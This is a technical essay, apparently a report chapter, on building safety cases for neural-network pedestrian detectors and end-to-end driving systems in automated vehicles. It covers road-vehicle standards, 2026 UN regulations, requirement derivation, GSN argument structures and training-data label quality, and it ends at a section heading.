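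Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, publicly claims that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Waymo's published top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk, a phrase also used in the title of its 2023 paper on the subject. The two claims are more alike than their wording suggests, because readers still have to ask what "acceptably" or "unreasonable" means. Waymo's version has the small advantage of using the industry's own definition of safety. Both claims are about whole vehicles, so any claim about a neural network has to come lower in the safety case. Loba and colleagues note that Aurora's public diagram resembles GSN but gives no evidence for its claims, so outsiders cannot judge from it whether Aurora has proved them.

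ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without any fault, lets developers justify a threshold in several ways. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles:

- *Globally at least as good* compares the new system with the one it replaces.
- *Positive risk balance* requires the safety benefits to outweigh any new risks.
- *As low as reasonably practicable* requires developers to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.
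- *Minimal endogenous mortality* compares the added risk with the natural death rate of the age group that is least likely to die.

The choice of criterion can change whether a system is judged safe. Suppose a fleet of robotaxis causes half as many deaths per kilometre as human drivers but kills twice as many pedestrians. The fleet would pass a test of overall risk balance, yet many people would call the risk to pedestrians unreasonable. Loba and colleagues therefore distinguish global criteria, which developers check with statistics on the whole fleet's driving, from criteria for particular scenarios, such as a pedestrian crossing at night. They want a safety case to meet both. Scenario criteria are more useful for the pedestrian detector because engineers can trace them to one component, but global statistics can reveal harm in scenarios that nobody listed. Loba and colleagues say that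 connecting the two kinds of criteria mathematically is still an open research problem.

### What the road-vehicle standards cover

No single standard covers everything that can go wrong with a neural network in a car. The table shows how each of five documents would apply to a car that hits a pedestrian in a dark coat on a rainy night. Its descriptions of scope draw on Abbaspour and colleagues, Loba and colleagues, and *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025).

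| Document | Scope | Possible cause of the collision |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | A memory fault changed the network's weights |
| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse | The network ran as built but did not recognise the pedestrian |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | AI in road vehicles | The training data contained too few dark coats in rain |
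| ISO/TS 5083:2025 | Complete automated driving systems, mainly at Levels 3 and 4 | The other sensors and the planner did not make up for the miss |
| UL 4600 | Criteria for judging an autonomous product's safety case | The case never considered pedestrians who are hard to see |

ISO 26262 grades each hazard by its severity, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily someone can still prevent that harm. The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, or the label "quality management" if the risk is low. In the table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce, a potentially fatal hazard in a common situation gets level B if a driver can easily control it and level D if nobody can. A driverless car's failure to brake for a pedestrian belongs at level D. Like the design assurance levels in aviation, this grade determines how rigorously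 developers must guard against faults, but not how many pedestrians the network may miss.

A low grade can also mislead. When Abbaspour and colleagues analysed the hands-off feature under ISO 26262, they rated unintended activation as "quality management" because the driver was still responsible for the car. When they analysed the same feature under ISO 21448, they found a hazard that could cause severe injuries and required an assessment of the remaining risk. A safety case that relied on the ISO 26262 grade would have omitted this hazard.

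ISO 21448 addresses the main problem with neural networks more directly. Developers set criteria for acceptable risk and turn them into "validation targets", measurable objectives for testing in simulation, on test tracks or on public roads. They must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and argue that unknown ones will not raise the total risk above the acceptable level. ISO/PAS 8800 adds a life cycle for the AI parts, including checks on the training and test data and on the network's behaviour in use.

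Loba and colleagues list ISO 26262, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 among the standards that call for a structured safety argument. UL 4600 focuses on the safety case, but it provides only criteria for assessing one, with no procedure for building it. None of these standards requires GSN. Developers often choose it because it helps them manage large arguments, although Loba and colleagues found no standard guidance on how to structure a GSN argument for an automated vehicle.

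Following all five would still not prove the top claim. Chen and colleagues, who include an engineer at Wayve, consider it difficult to rely on standards alone for end-to-end systems because so few validated standards exist for them.

### What the law required by late 2026

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The rules come in two texts because countries approve vehicles in different ways (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. It binds the countries that apply it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States, China and Canada, and has no legal force until a country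 writes it into its own law.

Both texts require a safety case. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, asked for views on the draft technical regulation in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), which lists "submission of a valid Safety Case" among the regulation's provisions. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the case must contain claims, arguments and evidence, and an authority or a designated assessor reviews it. It must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, because accident statistics include people who were drunk or looking at their phones. Manufacturers can present the case in GSN or another form.

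The rules contain few fixed tests. In the UN session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass marks. This lets manufacturers use new technology, but it also makes a weak argument more dangerous, because there may be no standard test to expose the problem. The rules also assume that the software does not change its own driving behaviour on the road, so the safety case covers the same network that runs in the car, at least until the next software update.

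Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put the date about a month away, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027. The rules' two texts follow separate legal procedures, which may explain the difference. Work on applying the rules had begun by October 2026, according to documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs. Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, partly because investigators may be unable to find out why such a system caused an accident. NHTSA was collecting comments for new voluntary guidance that might include a chapter on safety cases.

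The EU's own regulation on fully automated vehicles, in place since 2022, requires documentation showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and throughout its life. This documentation is in substance a safety case, and Loba and colleagues cite the regulation as expecting one. Under the EU's small-series scheme, a manufacturer can register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* made it possible to register unlimited numbers, but only for automated valet parking.

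Britain had not finished its rules. Its Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to be able to travel autonomously, "safely and legally". In June 2026 the government published draft principles for deciding whether a vehicle meets that test, in *Automated vehicles* (2026). CMS expects the full system in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). The draft principles did not settle whether applicants will need a safety case, because the government left the details of authorisation to a later consultation.

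### From a hazard to a requirement on the network

Developers of a network cannot directly test a phrase such as "no unreasonable risk", so they have to derive a measurable requirement from it in several steps. The numbers in the following example are illustrative, and a real project would have to justify each one.

The vehicle is a driverless taxi. Its operational design domain is city streets with a speed limit of 50 km/h, in daylight or under street lighting, on roads that may be wet but not icy.

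The hazard is that the taxi keeps driving towards a pedestrian in its path. The engineers derive a safety goal from this hazard, which is that the taxi must stop before it reaches a pedestrian standing in its path. "Safety goal" is ISO 26262's term for a top-level safety requirement on the vehicle and is unrelated to goals in GSN.

Next, the engineers work out how early the perception system has to report the pedestrian.

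| Part of the stopping distance | Illustrative calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the brakes act | 13.9 m/s × 0.5 s | 6.9 m |
| Braking | (13.9 m/s)² ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) | 16.1 m |
| Safety margin | Chosen by the engineers | 2.0 m |
| Total | | 25.0 m |

The perception system must therefore report the pedestrian while the taxi is still at least 25 metres away. This distance depends heavily on the operational design domain. At 30 km/h, the same calculation gives only 12 metres. At 50 km/h on a slippery road where the taxi can brake only half as hard, it gives 41 metres, so either the domain has to exclude icy roads or the taxi has to slow down on them. Driving slowly everywhere would reduce the risk of injury, but Loba and colleagues point out that it would also make travel worse for everyone, and society has to decide how much risk to accept for better travel.

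The last step is to turn the distance into a requirement on the network. Suppose engineers can expect the network to detect a pedestrian from 40 metres, and it processes ten images a second. The taxi moves 1.4 metres between images, so the network gets eleven images of the pedestrian before the taxi is too close to stop. To prevent sudden braking for a shadow, the software behind the network waits until the network has detected a pedestrian in three images in a row. The taxi will therefore still stop in time if the network misses the pedestrian in the first eight images but detects them in the last three. An engineer might write, "Between 40 and 25 metres, the network shall not miss a pedestrian in more than eight consecutive images."

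No network will achieve this for every pedestrian, so the requirement also needs a tolerated failure rate. Suppose the criteria for acceptable risk allow one such collision in 100 million kilometres, and the taxi has to brake for a pedestrian once every 1,000 kilometres. Then one in 100,000 encounters may end in a collision. If a separate radar system catches 99 of every 100 pedestrians that the network misses, the network may fail in 1 encounter out of 1,000. Testing this rate takes many encounters, but far fewer than testing a rate of 1 in 100,000.

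The engineers also have to limit false alarms. A network that reported a pedestrian in every image would never miss anyone, but the taxi would brake all the time and other cars would run into it.

This derivation assumes that the network outputs pedestrian detections. A pure end-to-end network outputs a path or driving commands, so its developers would have to write the requirement for those instead. For example, they could require the taxi to begin braking at least 25 metres from the pedestrian. They could test this, but they would learn less about the cause of a failure.

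### Underspecification, the semantic gap and the deductive gap

*Structuring Validation Targets of a Machine Learning Function Applied to Automated Driving* (Gauerhof, Munk and Burton, 2018) presents a safety case in GSN for a pedestrian detector. The case addresses three problems, called underspecification, the semantic gap and the deductive gap. These terms come from earlier work on testing and safety requirements, and engineers do not always use them in the same way. The taxi's requirement has a weakness corresponding to each problem.

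An underspecified requirement leaves out something that matters. The draft does not define "pedestrian", so it is unclear whether the term includes a wheelchair user, a person lying in the road or a toddler. It does not define a "miss" either. If the network detects every pedestrian but places one five metres too far away, the taxi may brake too late.

The EU's rules for automated valet parking are meant to address part of this problem. The manufacturer must specify the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the vehicle can detect and react to. Testers then place this object behind a curve, on a ramp or in the middle of a parking space, and the vehicle must stop for it. The test has a clear result, but its value depends on the object, because a vehicle that stops for a model of a ten-year-old may not stop for a toddler.

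Requirements that were once complete can also become outdated. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers who work on perception systems for vehicles. They found that networks and sensors often change faster than the written requirements, which then no longer describe what the system does. New abilities also bring expectations, for example about how fast the system reacts, that nobody writes down or tests. If the taxi got a camera with a longer range, both the eleven images and the eight tolerated misses would be wrong.

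The semantic gap is the difference in meaning between one level of requirement and the next. The safety goal is about people and collisions, whereas the requirement on the network is about images. Deriving one from the other takes facts about brakes, cameras and pedestrians as well as logic. The gap widens if developers use a common measure such as the share of pedestrians the network finds in a set of separate images.

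For example, a network might detect 90 percent of pedestrians. If its misses were spread at random, it would fail to produce three detections in a row within eleven images in about 1 encounter out of 360. But if it always missed the same tenth of pedestrians, such as those in dark coats, it would fail in 1 encounter out of 10. Its score would be the same in both cases, but the taxi would be 36 times as likely to lack the detections it needs to brake in the second. Real misses tend to cluster, because an image taken a tenth of a second later shows the same coat in the same light.

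A deductive gap exists when the lower requirement does not guarantee the higher one. The draft requirement has a serious gap. A network could detect the pedestrian in two images, miss the third, and keep repeating this pattern. It would never miss more than one image in a row, so it would easily meet the limit of eight. But it would also never detect the pedestrian three times in a row, so the taxi would never brake. The engineer correctly worked out how many misses the taxi can tolerate at the beginning, but wrote a rule that also permits harmful patterns later.

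A better version is "In at least 999 out of 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian who is in the taxi's path and visible from 40 metres, the network shall detect the pedestrian in at least three consecutive images before the distance falls to 25 metres." It still needs definitions of "pedestrian" and "detect", and a separate limit on false alarms.

Two assumptions behind this version need their own evidence. One is that the pedestrian is visible from 40 metres. The requirement does not cover someone who steps out from behind a parked van at 15 metres, and no improvement to the detector would let the taxi stop in time at 50 km/h. The planner has to slow the taxi near parked vans, so it needs a separate safety requirement.

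The other assumption is that the radar catches 99 of every 100 pedestrians that the network misses. If heavy rain impairs both the camera and the radar, the radar might catch only 90. The taxi would then hit pedestrians ten times as often as the criteria allow, even though the network met its requirement exactly.

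## Breaking the claim into a diagram of smaller claims

No single test report can show that a pedestrian detector meets its safety requirements, let alone that the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers therefore break the claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to match an item of evidence. They can do this in many ways, and the choice matters because a danger that fits under none of the smaller claims, such as the kettle's loose lid, gets no evidence.

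### The nn-dependability-kit diagram

Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, all then at fortiss, asked in *nn-dependability-kit* (2018) whether engineers could build neural networks with the discipline they bring to software for civil aircraft. They answered with open-source tools for checking networks and a GSN diagram that links the tools to claims. Cheng was also the first author of the 2017 proposal to drop MC/DC and trace neurons to features. The outline below follows the 2019 revision of *nn-dependability-kit* and keeps its numbering, which has gaps because the text does not discuss every element.

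- **Goal G1:** The neural network functions correctly.
  - **Assumptions A1 and A2:** There are no software faults and no hardware faults.
  - **Strategy S1:** Argument over the phases of the network's life cycle.
    - **Goal G2:** Data preparation is correct.
      - **Goal G6:** The labels on the data are correct.
      - **Goal G7:** The data cover all operating scenarios.
        - **Solutions Sn1 and Sn2:** A measure of scenario coverage, and a tool that suggests missing scenarios.
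    - **Goal G3:** Training and validation are correct.
      - **Goal G8:** The network gives correct outputs often enough.
        - **Goal G9:** It does so in the different operating scenarios.
      - **Goal G10:** Engineers understand the network's decisions.
        - **Assumption A5:** The network detects objects in images.
        - **Solutions Sn5 and Sn6:** Measures of which parts of an image affect the decision, and of what happens when something covers part of the object.
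    - **Goal G4:** The network performs correctly in testing and on new inputs.
      - **Solution Sn7:** Ordinary performance measures.
      - **Goal G11:** The network copes with known disturbances, such as haze.
        - **Solution Sn8:** A measure of the performance lost to each disturbance.
      - **Goal G12:** The network's behaviour matches a formal specification.
        - **Assumption A3:** Engineers can state the relevant knowledge formally.
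        - **Solution Sn9:** Formal verification.
    - **Goal G5:** The network functions correctly in operation.
      - **Strategy S3:** Compare each decision with similar cases from training.
        - **Solution Sn10:** A runtime monitor.

The strategy follows the order in which a team works, so each group of engineers can see which claims it has to support. But the goals are not fully independent. As an example of G7 failing, Cheng and colleagues describe a team that collects data only in sunny weather for a car that will also drive in snow. If the team takes its test images from the same collection, the network may still do well in the tests for G4. One gap in the data would then undermine both goals, and the test results would not show it.

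Four well-run phases would not prove G1 either, since one missed pedestrian would make it false. The runtime monitor under G5 warns when a decision resembles nothing in the training data, but the warning doesn't correct the decision and makes the car safer only if another part of the car responds, for example by slowing it down. A top claim about acceptable risk could account for that response, but G1 covers only the network.

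A1 and A2 are reasonable in a paper about learned behaviour, but a complete safety case would replace them with arguments about software and hardware faults, probably based on ISO 26262. G6 is about label quality, so it belongs in the confidence argument instead.

In a footnote, Cheng and colleagues warn that the diagram may be incomplete and offer it as a basis for extensions. They drew it to explain the purpose of their tools, so it is most detailed in the areas those tools cover. They describe no tool for checking labels, for example, although wrong labels would undermine both training and testing.

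### What became of the Audi component

Cheng and colleagues report one industrial use of the kit, in which engineers used a proprietary version to examine a Level 3 component that Audi had developed for highway manoeuvres. In the abstract, they credit the kit with improving the component's quality, but in the introduction they credit it only with helping to understand that quality. They give no measurements for either and don't name the component. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied an Audi network that uses camera images to compute the next point and direction for a car to follow. It may have been part of the same work.

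Audi's announced Level 3 product at the time was Traffic Jam Pilot, a feature for its A8 saloon. It would have driven the car at up to 60 km/h on divided highways while the driver read or watched a film. The component may have been meant for this product, although Cheng and colleagues do not say so.

Audi presented Traffic Jam Pilot in 2017 and dropped it for that generation of the A8 in April 2020. Hans-Joachim Rothenpieler, the company's head of technical development, said in Automotive News Europe's *Audi quits bid to give A8 Level 3 autonomy* (2020) that no legal framework existed for Level 3 driving and that Audi could not get such a function approved anywhere in the world. The A8 was also too far into its model life for Audi to wait. Germany had passed laws allowing drivers to hand over control, but international regulators had not agreed on how to approve the cars, according to Autovista24's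 *Audi A8 will not feature level 3 autonomy* (2020).

In August 2026 Audi introduced hands-free driving on its Q9, a large SUV, but only at Level 2. Carscoops' *Audi Gives Its Biggest SUV Level 2 Hands-Free Driving* (2026) reports that the driver remains responsible and that a camera checks whether the driver is paying attention. Audi cited law and timing when it dropped Traffic Jam Pilot, its planned Level 3 feature, so its stated reasons are not evidence for or against the kit. But because Audi dropped the feature, it never built up a safety record in customers' A8s.

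### Two projects that did not use the diagram

*Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (Sahu, Vállez and colleagues, 2020) gives more detail about two later projects, both outside driving, in which fortiss helped companies use the kit in 2019 and 2020. Ubotica was training a network to find signs of diabetic eye disease in images of the retina. ISSD was developing a system to detect pedestrians and stationary vehicles in road tunnels.

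Sahu and colleagues present the GSN diagram as a simple interface for choosing tools, but neither team used it. The fortiss engineers worked closely with both teams, so they chose the tools in discussion instead, after analysing each project's requirements and development process. Both teams left out scenario coverage and formal proof.

| Tool | Retinal images | Road tunnels |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario coverage | Skipped, because the images had few labels | Skipped, because conditions in a tunnel hardly vary |
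| Formal proof | Skipped, because the team did not understand the network's features well enough to state a property to prove | Skipped for the same reason, and because the team used a standard network |
| Neuron activity measures | Used | Used |
| Disturbance tests | Used | Used |
| Runtime monitor | Used | Skipped, because human operators cross-check the system |

The remaining tools did help the developers. Measurements of neuron activity suggested that the retinal network was larger than necessary, so Ubotica removed 74 percent of it and got similar accuracy in less than half the time. The runtime monitor found a few images that were unlike anything in the training data but that the network had classified with at least 92 percent confidence. In the tunnel project, disturbances such as image noise reduced the network's confidence by 95 percent on average, so ISSD trained new versions on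 disturbed images.

These are improvements to a product, and nobody assembled them into a safety case. Most of the reasons for skipping tools don't apply to driving, because conditions vary far more on a street than in a tunnel and a driverless taxi has no operator checking every detection. The reason for skipping formal proof does apply to networks that detect pedestrians in camera images, so assumption A3 in the diagram is likely to fail for many of them.

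Even in the tunnel, an explicit claim about scenarios could have been useful. Snow and haze can affect the cameras near the entrances. ISSD's retraining produced one network more robust to weather and another more robust to hardware noise, and the team chose the second because hardware noise affects more cameras. This may have been the right choice, but writing down the claim "the network detects pedestrians near the entrances in snow" would have required somebody to find evidence for it.

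### Splitting by cause or by stage

A team may prefer to split the claim by causes of failure. *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017) does this for a network that detects objects in camera images. Its top claim is that the remaining risk from the detector's functional insufficiencies (shortfalls that occur without any hardware fault or coding error) is acceptable. Five claims under it each rule out one cause of these insufficiencies.

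| Claim | Example of what could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The environment is well defined and the training data reflect it | Dangerous situations are too rare in the data |
| The network tolerates changes in the environment | Human drivers start to behave differently around automated cars |
| The network behaves uniformly across critical situations | A change too small for a person to notice makes it misclassify an object |
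| The network tolerates differences between the training computers and the car | The car filters its images differently |
| The network tolerates changes to the rest of the system | A new model of car has its camera at another height |

This split helps mainly by directing attention to specific dangers. The last two claims are easy to overlook in a list of phases, because a network can pass every laboratory test and still fail when engineers move it to another car. The problem of the pedestrian in a dark coat would fall under the first claim if the data contain too few dark coats, or under the third if the network detects people in light coats more reliably.

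The weakness, as with the kettle's hazard list, is that nobody can show that the list of causes is complete. Burton and colleagues collected theirs from earlier research and did not present the example as a comprehensive safety case. They also assume that the chosen type of network can meet its requirements, given the right data and settings. This is a large assumption, which a finished case should support with test results. A year later Gauerhof, Munk and Burton used a different list (underspecification, the semantic gap and the deductive gap), so even the same researchers did not settle on one set.

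A list of development stages is easier to complete because a project has a beginning and an end. The best-known method of this kind is AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at York published in 2021. It divides the work into six stages and provides an argument pattern for each. An argument pattern is a reusable GSN template with blanks for the details of a particular system, such as "{network} meets {requirement} in {operating environment}". For the driverless taxi's pedestrian detector, the stages might look like this:

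| AMLAS stage | What the developers have to argue | Example for the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | They know which of the vehicle's safety requirements the network must meet, and where | Report pedestrians in time to stop, on city streets |
| Requirements | The requirements on the network capture its share of the vehicle's requirements | Three detections in a row before 25 metres, in 999 of 1,000 encounters |
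| Data | The data are good enough for those requirements | Enough people in dark coats on wet nights |
| Learning | They chose and trained a suitable model | Reasons for the network's size and layout |
| Verification | The trained model meets the requirements on data kept back from its developers | Results from new encounters |
| Deployment | The model still meets them inside the vehicle | The same results with the taxi's own camera and computer |

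AMLAS resembles the nn-dependability-kit diagram but improves on its start and finish by beginning with what the vehicle needs from the network and ending with the network running in the vehicle. G1 in the kit's diagram has no link to the vehicle. AMLAS also requires developers to argue for the connections between stages, for example that their data requirements follow from the safety requirements. If the safety requirements cover night driving and the data requirements don't, developers should notice the mismatch before training begins.

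*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) lists AMLAS among recent methods for assuring learned components. Engineers have applied some of these methods to driving systems, including the pedestrian emergency braking system SMIRK and the part of Baidu's Apollo software that predicts how other road users will move.

A pattern saves work and helps developers remember claims they might forget, but it doesn't show whether their evidence is strong enough. Two teams could fill in the same data pattern, one with a thousand images of people in dark coats and the other with ten, and their diagrams would look almost identical.

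### Claims about what the network has learned

A network can give the right answer for a bad reason. It might recognise pedestrians by the pavement behind them, for instance, and then miss one in the middle of the road. Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, therefore added claims about the inside of the network. They worked at Continental, a car-parts supplier. The relevant part of their diagram is:

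- **Goal G4:** The probability of a systematic fault in the network is low.
  - **Goal G5:** The network performs safely on a representative test set.
  - **Goal G7:** The network is robust.
  - **Goal G6:** The network uses the correct concepts and relations.
    - **Goal G8:** It uses the essential concepts.
    - **Goal G9:** It applies sensible reasoning.
      - **Goal G10:** It includes knowledge from experts in the field.
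      - **Goal G11:** The rules that engineers extract from it are sensible.

A concept here is something a person could name, such as a foot or a digit. Once engineers can find concepts inside the network, they can state rules about them, for example that a head usually belongs to a pedestrian. Schwalbe and Schels give another example, that detection should not depend on the colour of a pedestrian's clothes. A network with the dark-coat problem breaks this rule.

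To see whether engineers could measure a network's use of concepts, Schwalbe and Schels trained a network to recognise 15 kinds of traffic sign. It classified 98.2 percent of them correctly. They then tested whether one of its middle layers could be used to find the digit "3" on speed limit signs. They trained a simple classifier to tell, from the numbers the layer produced for a small window of the image, whether the window was centred on a "3". If the classifier succeeds, the layer contains information about the digit. They scored the classifier by how much the area it marked overlapped with the digit's true area, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

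The best version scored 0.47 on average. Training the same simple classifier in other ways gave scores as low as 0.01, although the traffic-sign network had not changed. A low score may therefore mean that the network lacks the concept, or only that the engineers trained their classifier badly. Even a high score would not support G8 by itself, because a network can contain information about a digit without using it. Schwalbe and Schels suggest also measuring how strongly the concept affects the network's decision. They had not yet tried their method on pedestrian detection.

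Claims about concepts are more convincing as additional support than as the core of a safety case. Schwalbe and colleagues moved toward using them this way later the same year in *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception* (2020). Their template for pedestrian detection addresses deep networks' opacity, ordinary performance problems, incorrect internal logic and instability. They stress that the argument needs diverse evidence.

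### Claims about measured risk

None of these splits shows how good the evidence has to be. For example, some tools measure what share of a network's neurons the tests activate, but nobody knows what share would make a pedestrian detector safe, so any pass mark a team writes into its diagram is a guess.

One way around this is to split the top claim according to the criteria for acceptable risk. The first smaller claim is that the network meets a numerical target, such as failing in no more than 1 encounter out of 1,000. Tests on new data support this claim with a stated level of statistical confidence. The second is that the developers have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and the evidence for it comes from work done during training and analysis. The developers need no pass mark for neuron activation, because they can keep improving the network until further effort brings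 little benefit.

The case needs both claims. A network that misreads one stop sign in 200 might be the best anyone can build and still be far too dangerous for a driverless car. Another network might meet its target even though its developers ignored a cheap way to make it safer.

This split makes the purpose of each piece of evidence clear, but a target for the average failure rate can hide a dangerous pattern. If 1 encounter in 100 involves a person in a dark coat at night, a detector that fails in a tenth of those encounters and in no others still meets the target of 1 in 1,000. Developers would need to think of such groups first and then set separate targets for them. It is also hard to say when further effort stops being reasonable, because there is little research on how much safety each measure adds.

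The approaches work best together. For the taxi, the developers could put the numerical target and the duty to reduce risk near the top, and use the AMLAS stages to organise the evidence below. They could then use the list of causes from Burton and colleagues as a checklist to find groups of pedestrians, or changes to the car, that the targets and stages do not cover.

### Networks that drive and take instructions

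A pedestrian detector has one job, so it is fairly easy to say what its safety case should cover. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that traditional safety cases divide the top claim into claims about components whose behaviour engineers understand well. They argue that this is not enough for modern AI systems, partly because engineers cannot interpret the inner workings of large networks. Networks that do the whole driving task have the same problem, and some also take instructions from passengers in ordinary language.

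Yu and colleagues built a GSN safety case for one such system, SimLingo, which drives in a simulator called CARLA. It is a vision-language-action model, meaning that it takes in camera images and text and produces both driving actions and text. They began with a standard hazard analysis, in which engineers list a system's functions and work out what happens if each one fails in various driving situations. Because such an analysis normally covers only dangerous events, they added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the system follows a harmless instruction. The upper part of the resulting case includes these elements:

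- **Goal G1.1:** SimLingo is sufficiently safe.
  - **Context C1.1:** SimLingo runs in the CARLA simulator.
  - **Context C1.6:** SimLingo uses a camera as its sensor.
  - **Strategy S1.1:** Argument over SimLingo's main functions.
    - **Goal:** SimLingo processes the information from the camera properly.
    - **Goal G3.2:** SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions.
    - **Goal G3.3:** SimLingo accepts safe instructions.

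Yu and colleagues turned G3.2 and G3.3 into reusable patterns, also drawing on scenarios from a similar system called LMDrive. Both patterns split the claim by driving situation. The hazard analysis lists nine situations, including crossing an intersection, changing lanes, overtaking and reversing.

The two patterns belong together because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy G3.2 perfectly. A pedestrian detector needs a limit on false alarms for the same reason. Yu and colleagues say SimLingo should accept safe instructions because it has to reach its destination without collecting too many penalty points in the simulator. A better reason on a real road would be that a passenger who shouts "stop" may have seen a child that the car has missed.

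The case still contains a goal about perception, even though SimLingo has no separate perception stage. That goal is reasonable but hard to support, because a network that turns images directly into actions may not output a list of pedestrians for engineers to check. SimLingo can generate text describing its driving, but a correct description of a pedestrian would not prove that the pedestrian influenced the steering.

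The claims about instructions also involve perception. Yu and colleagues note that whether an instruction is dangerous depends on the context. "Reverse" is harmless in an empty car park but may be fatal if someone is standing behind the car. To reject it at the right moment, the system has to know what is behind the car, so the evidence for G3.2 has to cover perception as well as language understanding.

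The patterns are an early proposal. They do not yet cover ambiguous instructions or ones worded to trick the system, and C1.1 restricts the whole case to a simulator. The procedure for building the case has a more basic weakness. In its last step, the engineer searches the system's existing documents for a suitable solution to each of the lowest goals and attaches it, but the published steps don't cover what to do if there isn't one. In that case, the engineer should mark the goal as undeveloped with GSN's hollow diamond.

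## Showing that the data cover the driving conditions

The taxi's developers train the pedestrian detector on one set of labelled recordings. They use another set to show that it meets its requirement, three detections in a row before 25 metres in 999 of 1,000 encounters. The test result supports that requirement only if four claims about the data are true:

- The labels are correct.
- The data cover the operational design domain.
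- The test data are separate from the training data.
- The test results reflect how often each condition occurs on the road.

When these claims are about the test data, they belong in the confidence argument. The nn-dependability-kit diagram includes only the first two claims, as G6 and G7.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires of data

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes how ISO/PAS 8800, the road-vehicle standard for AI, treats a data set much like a safety-critical component. Developers write requirements for the data set, design it, collect and label the data, check the data set against the requirements and keep it up to date. The standard lists nine properties that the requirements should address: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality (whether the data are still current), traceability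 and verifiability.

Abbaspour and colleagues give some sample requirements. One is that the data contain at least 10,000 images, all annotated, so a set of 11,000 images with 9,500 annotated would fail. This is easy to check, but 10,000 annotated images of an empty motorway would pass. Another limits the pedestrians in the data to those who are at most 70 percent hidden. That probably makes the labels more reliable, but a test set built to this rule would not include children who are 80 percent hidden behind parked cars, even though the taxi will encounter them.

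They say that reviewers should confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate, but they show no calculation. ISO/PAS 8800 does not provide one either. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the standard assumes that developers have already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the network. The taxi's developers therefore have to calculate the size of their test set from the failure rate they want to demonstrate.

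### Are the labels correct?

KITTI is a widely used public set of driving images. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues had several people relabel the pedestrians in a subset of these images and found that at least 18 percent of the pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. Software for finding label errors missed up to 66 percent of these errors, so a clean report from such a tool is weak evidence for G6.

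The same group later re-labelled seven kinds of object in all 7,481 of KITTI's training images and checked three other data sets. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) report that the number of labelled objects rose by 60 percent in KITTI but only 5.1 percent in Cityscapes, another set of street scenes. The KITTI figure overstates the problem because the original annotators deliberately left some regions unlabelled, and many of the added objects are tiny or partly hidden. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall that nearly all annotators agreed on, the missing labels equalled only 2.4 percent of the original number.

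For the taxi, however, 2.4 percent may be too optimistic. KITTI's camera has a focal length of about 720 pixels, so a person 1.7 metres tall appears 40 pixels tall at about 31 metres and 31 pixels tall at 40 metres. The taxi's requirement covers distances from 40 to 25 metres. With a similar camera, that person would appear too small for the stricter count over more than half of that range.

Missing labels can also make a network look better than it is. Penquitt and colleagues tested a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, and it scored 78.5 out of 100 against those labels but 27.3 against the corrected ones. The score of Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 with the corrected labels, probably because some of its supposed false alarms were real objects without labels. Penquitt and colleagues found that the ranking of detectors was largely stable across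 the data sets, but on KITTI the corrected labels moved Grounding DINO ahead of the other detector.

This is probably because the first detector had learned to ignore the objects that KITTI's annotators ignored. The original test labels had the same gaps, so these misses did not count as errors. A reviewer should therefore ask for a random sample of test images to be independently relabelled, and for the share of pedestrians missing from the original labels at the distances that matter. Even this gives only an estimate, since experts who checked the corrected KITTI labels found that 11.6 percent of visible objects were still missing.

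### Counting pairs of conditions

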